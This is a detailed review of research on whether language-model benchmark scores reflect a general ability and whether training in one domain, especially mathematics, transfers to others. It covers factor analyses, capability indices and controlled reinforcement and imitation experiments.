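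Burnell and colleagues' results conflict less with Ilić and Gignac's than they appear to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a broader factor could lie behind them. Their statistical model also fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few models. They included tests of raw text prediction, which Ilić and Gignac did not. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with text prediction (−0.50). Test scores will naturally show more than one factor if the tests include a skill that developers were giving up to improve others.

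Krakauer's 90% is also weaker evidence than a comparison with Ilić and Gignac's 66% suggests, because it comes from a method that gives higher figures, applied to only five tests and 19 models released up to two years apart.

### Correlation without transfer, and transfer without correlation

Suppose a developer spends equal amounts on mathematics and law, and neither skill affects the other. Its successive models might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on both tests. The correlation would be 1, and a single component would capture all of the variance, even though there was no transfer. If the developer then stopped spending on law, the next model might score 90 in mathematics but remain at 80 in law.

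Scores can also be negatively correlated across models when transfer does occur. Suppose every point gained through training in mathematics adds a quarter of a point in law, and vice versa. Three developers start with models that score 40 on both tests, and each can afford enough training to gain 20 points directly. The first trains only on mathematics and ends up with 60 in mathematics and 45 in law. The second trains only on law and ends up with 45 in mathematics and 60 in law. The third splits the training equally and gets 52.5 on both. The correlation across the three models is −1, even though training in either subject improved scores in both.

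The correlation between test scores depends on how developers divide their effort as well as on how skills affect each other. Transfer is what would happen to other skills if a developer changed the training, and comparing the scores of finished models can't show that unless developers happened to make the right changes.

Correlations are still useful for prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimated a model's other scores from five benchmarks, with a median error of about 4 percentage points. The five covered expert science questions, general academic knowledge, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. The median error was 4.8 points when they predicted scores for newly released models using only data from before each release and five of the model's own scores. This method works whether a shared ability or similar budgets link the scores. But if budgets explain the link, the predictions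 will fail for a company that trains its model on mathematics alone.

### Release date

New models are better than old ones at almost everything, so scores on almost any two tests correlate. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures. Its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. A benchmark that covers only models released within about a year can show more disagreement with other tests.

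Krakauer removed the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model fell above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, the average correlation between the five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Every correlation was still positive, so a model that was unusually good at mathematics for its date was usually also good at coding for its date.

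The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a fall in the share of variance held by the first component. On the five benchmarks, that share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Models came to resemble one another less in their strengths and weaknesses, while their level of capability kept rising throughout. Krakauer's paper attributes the change to companies beginning to specialise after a period in which they all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data.

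That may be right, but each period contained only seven models with complete scores. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, the real differences between their scores shrink, and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation. A further fall to 64% after September 2024 is based on four models and four benchmarks. In the periods with enough models for parallel analysis, no second component passed that test.

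Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills off against others. After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If *K* tests contribute about equally to the first component, as these did, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on some tests must be below zero on others. If the remainders are about equally spread out, their correlations average −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's average is almost exactly what we would expect without any trade-off.

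### Model size

Large models also tend to do better than small ones on most tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied the effect of size using 4,395 openly available models that one leaderboard had run on the same 19 tasks, which ranged from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

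In the original scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, and built a statistical model in which size affects the factors directly and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. This produced two factors of similar importance, which accounted for 41% and 36%. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without adding size, the figures were 41% and 37%. The single factor therefore split because of the curve, and accounting for size made almost no difference.

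Researchers should remove the effect of model size if they want to know whether training on mathematics improves performance in law, but not if they want to know whether scaling up AI will improve everything, since size is a large part of that answer. If adding parameters improves performance in every domain, the gain spreads across all domains, including those nobody targeted. It needn't involve transfer, though. A larger network might simply learn more from the legal texts in its training data and, separately, more from the mathematical ones.

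### Missing scores and the choice of tests

Most models have never been run on most tests. Only 23% of the cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table contain a score, and the scores come from many publishers, who tested models under different conditions. Before looking for components, Epoch AI filled each gap in its data with the average score of the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar results on some tests will have similar results on others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to find out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also analysed parts of their table with no gaps, which avoids this problem, but those parts over-represent popular benchmarks. Kearns's data had the fewest of these problems, because almost every model had complete scores from the same procedure.

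The choice of tests has a larger effect. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing a few benchmarks that predict the rest, found that two components were enough to explain 90% of the variance in 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, it took eight components to explain the same share. Many of the tests in these studies are nearly the same test. For example, Ilić and Gignac included one test on American history and one on European history, which correlated at 0.97.

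A test of something unusual would be more informative. Epoch AI suggests finding one and checking whether it follows the general factor, but points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this check with a version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks. But they tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. When they combined this test with their tests of spatial memory and mental flexibility, the correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.86.

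The dominant factor in one set of tests may also differ from the dominant factor in another. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of creativity tests, found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores on six kinds of creative work. This factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It should have mostly disappeared if creative ability were only general reasoning.

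The software around a model also affects how strongly benchmark scores correlate. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and work through tasks in many steps. When eight models ran in the same software, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance in scores. When the software varied as well, the first component's share fell to 67.1%, and a second component appeared that reflected the software.

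The studies still find a general factor, but a smaller one. Among models of the same age, or of the same size, those that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. Neither Krakauer nor Kearns controlled for both age and size, so the remaining correlation could be weaker than either found. It could also arise without transfer, because some companies have more money, better data and better engineers, and use them on everything.

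### Why human intelligence is a useful comparison

People's scores on different mental tests correlate too. According to Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor, which psychologists call *g* or general intelligence, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. The correlation of 0.73 they found among language models is considerably higher. They think this is partly because models don't get tired and can answer hundreds of questions, which makes their scores more reliable. The models' tests were also narrower than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. But even on verbal tests alone, human scores correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

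Correlation between skills is weak evidence of transfer, because training people in one skill usually doesn't noticeably improve the others. In 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that the improvement carried over only partly to larger figures and other shapes. More recently, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many experiments on whether learning chess, learning music or exercising working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) makes people better at schoolwork or reasoning. The average benefits were small, and they were close to zero in the better experiments, which compared the trainees with people who took up some other activity.

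A person who is good at chess is likely to be above average at arithmetic, but teaching people chess does little to improve their arithmetic. Krakauer reviews several explanations psychologists have proposed for why human abilities correlate, each with different implications for training.

The oldest explanation for correlated test scores is a common cause. Charles Spearman, who discovered in 1904 that people's scores on different tests are correlated, thought that a single mental capacity contributes to performance on every test. If so, practice at one task helps with others only if it increases that capacity. Learning chess openings, for example, probably doesn't help with anything else.

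Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, explains correlated test scores without assuming a general capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated elements, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests share about 250. If people differ independently in each element, the correlation between the tests is 250/500, or 0.5, which is about what psychologists find. On this theory, practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that it improves elements the two tasks share. Weak far transfer would then mean that practice mostly builds techniques specific to one task.

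A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more history, which in turn makes it easier to read about history. If this theory is right, training one ability should eventually improve others. Most training experiments have failed to show this, which is a problem for the theory unless the effects are small or take years to build up.

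All three explanations could apply to language models. Size or good training data could be a common cause. Benchmarks could overlap in the way Thomson described, since most require a model to read instructions and many require arithmetic. A model that learns to program can also check its answers to mathematics problems by running code, which is a kind of mutualism. In addition, developers design models to do well on a list of tests that customers care about, which could explain correlated scores in models but not in people.

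People's test scores correlate even though training in one skill does little for their others, so correlated scores alone don't show that training transfers between a model's skills. But the human evidence doesn't show that transfer in models is weak, either. An adult who takes up chess adds a few dozen hours of practice to decades of other learning, while a developer can change a large part of everything a model ever learns. Human differences in *g* also exist before a training experiment begins, whereas differences between models come entirely from choices about design and training. Developers can therefore probably increase whatever lies behind the models' general factor.

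### Scoring tasks on 18 abilities

A different approach is to decide in advance which abilities matter and measure how much each task demands of them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method for doing this called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which *Nature* published in April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

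The method uses 18 dimensions, including attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different subjects. Each question gets a level on each dimension, usually from 0 to 5, according to written rules. For example, simple arithmetic gets a low level for quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof gets a high one. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and tested 15 language models on them. A model's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, the method compares the model's 18 abilities with the question's 18 demands.

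The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the method predicts a model's success. If you pick at random one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the method gave the correct one a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks the method had not seen. Across all 15 models, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on unseen tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%, but this seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

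The scoring of tasks also suggests that benchmarks can correlate because they require some of the same knowledge, even when the abilities they are named after don't affect each other. Microsoft gives the example of a logical reasoning test that also depends heavily on specialised knowledge. If a science test and a reasoning test both require chemistry, a model that learns more chemistry will improve on both, even if its reasoning stays the same.

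In an essay on why the field should adopt their method, the ADeLe Team object to explaining language models with one, two or three factors. Factor analysis can detect only abilities in which the models under study differ. Almost every current model writes grammatical English, so grammar explains none of the variation among them, however important it is. An ability that every model lacks goes undetected for the same reason. The population of AI models also changes every few months, much faster than human populations do, and the factors can change with it. The team also think the benchmarks in these studies cover too little of what models do, and they blame both problems for the studies' conflicting results.

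This is a strong objection to treating the general factor as a list of what models can do. But the team go too far when they call it inconsistent to believe both in a few underlying abilities and in jaggedness, which means that one system performs very differently on tasks people find similarly hard. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics, and 10, 20 and 30 at guiding a robot. Each model is much better at mathematics, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Weaknesses that all models share don't lower the correlation, so jaggedness and a strong general factor can easily exist together.

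ADeLe doesn't show whether the shared-ability or the separate-investment account is right either. The researchers chose the 18 dimensions, so that number isn't a finding about models, and the method could make good predictions even if all 18 abilities always rose together. The profiles give slight evidence of uneven progress, since newer models generally beat older ones but not on every ability. They also give slight evidence of spread. Models that OpenAI and others trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at social inference and at working out what a user wants. But these comparisons are between finished products, and their developers may have changed much more than the training in reasoning.

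### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can be used for

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale of general capability, using whatever benchmark scores are available. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, who used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

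1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

With a slope of 0.1, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 20 points more capable should score 88%, and one 20 points less capable, 12%. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

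The index is most useful for comparing models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. An old model may have scores only on easy benchmarks where every new model would score near the maximum, and a new model only on hard ones where the old model would score near zero. Models tested on both kinds link the two, so the index can track progress over many years even though individual benchmarks become too easy within a few. Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to check whether the index would reveal a sudden speed-up in progress, which might happen if AI systems automated AI research. In these simulations, the index could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months.

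Test scores can correlate across models without transfer between tasks. Ho and colleagues call the assumption of a single capability over-simplified. An average of separately funded skills would track overall progress just as well. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but this isn't independent support for a single ability because Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

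The index can give a low score to a specialised model that is excellent in its own field, and it can overrate models whose developers have trained them to do well on particular benchmarks. To show differences between domains, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160. A forecaster could watch for that gap to widen to judge whether progress in mathematics is spreading, although a widening gap would not show how much of the progress elsewhere came from mathematics.

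## Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others

An experiment can isolate the effect of training on mathematics, which a comparison of finished models can't. Researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then give the original and the copy the same tests in other domains. The two differ only in that training, so it caused any difference in their coding scores that is larger than chance would explain.

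It is harder to tell what the copy learned. It may now reason more carefully, which would help in many domains, or it may only have learned to finish its answers and write them where the marking program checks. As with the chess lessons, a fair test needs a control group, in this case another copy given the same amount of training on something unrelated.

### Training on mathematics by reward and by imitation

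Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that developers had trained further to reason. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as coding and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently did better outside mathematics than those trained by imitation.

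This audit has the same weakness as any comparison of finished models. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning among released models, but they treat it only as an observed pattern because the models also differed in their starting points and training data.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It was a *base model*, meaning it had gone through pretraining but none of the later stages. They trained copies of it on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer. The others learned to imitate worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers had discarded those with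 wrong final answers. One imitation copy saw solutions with long reasoning, and another saw shorter solutions without it.

The table gives percentage scores for the original model, the reinforcement copy and the copy that imitated long reasoning.

| Test | Original | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
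| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two copies improved about equally at mathematics, but one became better at coding and the other became worse. Reinforcement left instruction-following almost unchanged, while imitation lowered the model's score by 27 points. The effect of a gain in mathematics on other domains therefore depends on how the model learned the mathematics, and it can be negative.

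Huan and colleagues looked for the cause in the words the copies used. They asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, then checked which words each copy was more likely to use than the original model. They found 14 such changes in the reinforcement copy's reply and 158 in the imitation copy's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", so the imitation copy had apparently learned to reason at length even where this didn't help, as in writing an email. That could easily lower scores for following instructions, though this is a single example.

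They also measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved from the original's. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the reinforcement copy had an average shift of 36.9 and an average score of 53.2%, while the imitation copy had an average shift of 38.2 and an average score of 21.1%. The difference in shift is too small to account for the 32-point gap in scores.

### What the Transferability Index measures

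Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number, the *Transferability Index*. They first calculate a relative gain for each test:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They then average the relative gains within each group of tests:

index = 100 × average relative gain outside mathematics / average relative gain in mathematics

A value of 100 means that scores rose by the same proportion in both groups, and a negative value means that scores outside mathematics fell. For the reinforcement copy, the printed index for other reasoning tasks is 79.6. Readers could easily take this to mean that four-fifths of the mathematical gain carried over to science, coding, planning and medicine.

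The scores in the same table don't support that reading. The relative gains were 35% in science, 37% in coding, 511% in planning and 7% in medicine, an average of 148%. The average in mathematics was 176%, so the index should be 83.9. The printed average score for these tasks, 60.0%, is also wrong, because the four scores average 51.0%. More seriously, the index depends almost entirely on the planning benchmark, ACPBench, without which it falls to 15.0.

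The original model probably scored low on ACPBench because it failed to give its answers in the expected form, so the gain after training probably doesn't reflect better planning. The original scored only 10.7%, while all three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%, including the two that had become worse at coding.

The index also obscures the difference between reinforcement and imitation. For the copy that imitated long reasoning, the correct value is 85.7, slightly higher than for reinforcement. (The printed value is 68.6, which is also the copy's score on ACPBench.) Without ACPBench, this copy's index is −0.5. The copy that imitated short solutions has the highest index, 741.5, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, and this copy's average mathematics score rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%.

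For tasks that need little reasoning, the published transfer index of 29.3 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning is correct, but it falls to 4.6 without CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The original model scored only 10.0% on CoQA, and low starting scores can distort the index. For this reason, Yang, Wu and colleagues, who use a version of the index for transfer between languages, use it only alongside ordinary accuracy.

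The copy trained with reinforcement learning gained an average of 26 percentage points in mathematics and 9.5 in science, coding and medicine. This is good evidence of transfer, but the gains outside mathematics were much smaller and very uneven.

### The same problems, a different model

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement training with the same mathematics problems on two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both became better at mathematics, but on many tests in other domains one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not produce gains everywhere.

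Imitating worked solutions made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The solutions came from another Qwen model, which may explain why Qwen lost less by copying them.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy, such as exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours the strategies that worked on the training problems. On a new problem, the model keeps the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, and keeps its original preferences among them. After enough training,

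chance of a working strategy = *P*(kept and working) / *P*(kept)

where *P* is the original model's probability of choosing a strategy of that kind.

Suppose that, on a coding problem, the original model tries exhaustive search 20% of the time, a formula 30% and step-by-step simulation 50%. Mathematics training keeps only search and the formula, which together made up 50% of its attempts. If only search works, the chance of choosing it rises from 20% to 0.2/0.5 = 40%. If only simulation works, the chance of choosing it falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one coding problem and hurt with another. Imitation is riskier under these assumptions because it reinforces only the strategies in the worked solutions, even if others would have worked.

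This is a plausible account of why transfer varies so much, but it would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict results. After the fact, they can explain almost any pattern of gains and losses by supposing that training favoured the right or wrong strategies.

Later work also suggests that imitation is not harmful in itself. *ROSS* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B further on mathematics, using answers the model itself had written. Its method, which trains on selected parts of those answers, improved every coding and instruction-following score it measured. Plain imitation of the model's own correct answers did even better on two coding tests and one instruction-following test. The damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from copying a different model's way of writing.

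### Which domains benefit from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it), and answering questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 models, each on one domain, then tested every copy on all six.

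Models improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other domains, but they hardly improved at logic, simulation or table tasks unless trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In mathematics and coding, training on other domains helped mostly with the easier tests.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained each copy of the model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows gains in percentage points.

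| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic. If the logic problems had helped with mathematics by improving a general ability to reason, we would expect the mathematics problems to have helped more with logic than they did.

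The large gains in science are no evidence that the model had learned to reason about science, because its scores stayed below what guessing would achieve. The test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, and after training on logic it scored 21.5%.

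Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained copies on one domain after another. In these tests, a copy trained only on science scored 38.3% in science. Further training on mathematics reduced its science score to 25.4%, while a copy trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%. With three domains, training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 69%, and the reverse order gave 56%. Mixing all three from the start gave 72%. Some of the negative transfer in these experiments therefore comes from training on one domain at a time, which large developers don't need to do.

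The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared training on all their mathematics problems with training on a harder selection. The harder selection gave a better score on AIME 2024 (21.7% instead of 15.8%) but a worse one on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple coding (73.1% instead of 82.3%). A developer who aims for the best mathematics score may therefore get less transfer.

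A model can score well on mathematics and close to zero on logic puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team built by training Qwen2.5-32B mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. The model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 and 45.2% on the puzzles. These results are a serious problem for the strong claim that every domain improves together. However, the marking gave credit for partly correct grids, so a score as low as 0.5% may mean that the mathematics model did not fill in the grid as instructed.

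Gains can be patchy even between tasks that look alike:

- In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters in one of six negotiation games at a time. Practice at haggling in one game raised its score in another haggling game from 0.174 to 0.491. But a copy that became very good at the second game was, on average, no better than the original at the other five, and practice at scheduling meetings made the model worse at some of the others.
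- In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), researchers trained models to revise a conclusion when someone withdraws the evidence for it. The models improved in the domain they trained on, but gains in three other domains varied with the model and the pair of domains.
- Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on English mathematics problems. On translated versions of the same test, it still scored 27 points lower on average in other languages than in English. Adding Russian versions of the training problems helped more than adding the same number of new English ones.

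### Bringing out an old ability or teaching a new one

Both multi-domain studies suggest that the imbalance comes from pretraining. Qwen models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, so they may have mathematical abilities that they don't reliably use, and training on almost any kind of problem could bring these out. Researchers call this *elicitation*, as opposed to teaching a model something new. Their pretraining data probably included far fewer logic puzzles about islanders who lie, so there is less ability to bring out. Neither study measured what was in the pretraining data, but the explanation is testable. If training merely elicits mathematical ability, then training with no useful content should work as well.

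In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, by rewarding its answers at random, regardless of whether they were correct. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded only correct answers.

A random reward can have a consistent effect because the training method uses *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the model. According to *Spurious Rewards*, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Training with random rewards made it write code more often.

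This explanation is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable rewards, points out that Llama and OLMo models improved little under random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely vanished on a more recent competition, AIME 2025. Qwen may have already seen the questions in older tests. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. But Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can also help when a model has not seen the questions, so memory may not fully explain the gains.

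*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with strings of random tokens (words or parts of words) and again rewarded the answers by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The instruction alone seems to have prompted useful behaviour, which some of the random rewards then reinforced. The pattern appeared in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models.

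These results weaken the evidence for transfer into mathematics. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science, logic or puzzles, its MATH500 score rose by 18 to 24 points. Random rewards raised scores on the same test by about as much, although in a different Qwen model. To show that logic problems teach something useful for mathematics, researchers would have to compare a model trained on logic problems with a copy given random rewards on the same problems.

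### Models with nothing to elicit

A model that has skipped pretraining has no hidden abilities, so elicitation can't explain anything it learns later. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained both such models and normally pretrained ones to imitate worked answers in either mathematics or coding. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, far more than the other experiments here used.

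The models without pretraining did surprisingly well in the domain they trained on. One with 14 billion parameters solved 51% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 60% for its pretrained counterpart. This is clear evidence that enough later training can teach new abilities. But all of these models, whether trained on coding or mathematics, scored zero in the other domain.

This experiment is better evidence of how badly heavy imitation in one domain can damage performance in others than of what pretraining contributes to transfer. The models without pretraining failed to transfer, as the elicitation explanation predicts, but the pretrained models failed almost as completely. After training on coding, none of the pretrained models solved more than 0.1% of MATH500 problems on the first try. Before that training, the 14-billion-parameter model had scored 13.6%, or 56.5% when the researchers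 accepted answers in any format. The model may have responded to every question as if it were a coding task, since it seems unlikely that it forgot nearly all of its mathematics.

### Signs of new learning

Researchers can also look for new abilities by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up with enough attempts. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their original 7-billion-parameter model had caught up with the trained one after 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, but it did not catch up on zebra puzzles. This fits the idea that training mostly elicited existing ability in mathematics but taught something new in logic.

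Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on mathematics and found that its first-attempt accuracy on BoxNet, a difficult reasoning task outside mathematics, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of BoxNet problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On most tests, especially in mathematics, that share fell even though first-attempt accuracy rose.

Even the gain on BoxNet may not show that the model learned a new strategy. If the original model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training that only makes the same strategy ten times more frequent would raise that chance to 64%.

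Cheng, Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by sorting answers by the strategy they used. They found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But the same difficulty applies, because a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Elicitation can still greatly expand what a model can do, since an ability that shows up once in 10,000 attempts has little practical use. But it only works in domains where pretraining has already given the model some ability.

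### Teaching mathematics without mathematics problems

Mathematical skill can also spread when one model teaches another. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model rates each word. Training makes a word more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

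Student models trained only on coding or science questions came close to their teachers' level in mathematics, and those trained on instruction-following questions also gained some mathematical skill. Training on mathematics, in turn, improved students' coding. Within mathematics, it made almost no difference whether the teacher could solve the training problems. The students seem to have learned a general way of reasoning rather than the answers.

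The transfer was strong mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. In one comparison, a more capable teacher from a different base model produced a much weaker student. Li, Kong and colleagues measured how often teacher and student agreed on the 16 most likely next words. Agreement rose during training when the two shared a base model, but stayed flat or fell when they did not.

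The teacher's mathematics training must have changed its behaviour well beyond mathematics, as the shared-ability account predicts. If the training had affected only how the teacher handles mathematics, its ratings of science answers could not have passed on its mathematical skill. The result doesn't mean that science questions teach mathematics, since the teacher already had that skill.

Weaknesses spread in the same way. One teacher was strong in mathematics but worse than its student in science. Training with it lowered the student's science score below its starting point, whether the practice questions were about mathematics or science. Assigning each of several teachers its own subject did not keep their effects separate. In one experiment, a teacher from a different base model taught mathematics, while one that shared the student's base model taught science and instruction following.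 As the researchers increased the share of mathematics questions, the student became worse at mathematics, because it learned less from the teacher that shared its base model, which it could copy more easily.

### Larger models and missing experiments

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Results from larger models are mixed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer responds to typed commands. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its predictions also improved in three areas it had not practised in this stage: software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to other programs (53.5 to 58.5). The researchers think the model learned general facts about how actions lead to results. But these gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which also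 fits elicitation, or simply learning what a good prediction should look like.

The starting model in *ROSS* had already received further training, so it had presumably learned to format its answers. After the researchers trained it on coding alone, its score fell by 1.8 points on one mathematics competition and rose by 1.6 and 2.7 points on two others. Each competition has 30 problems, so each change is smaller than the value of one problem. This is only one experiment, and the same model did improve at coding after training on mathematics. Still, some of the large gains in earlier studies may depend on starting from a base model that had never learned how to answer questions.

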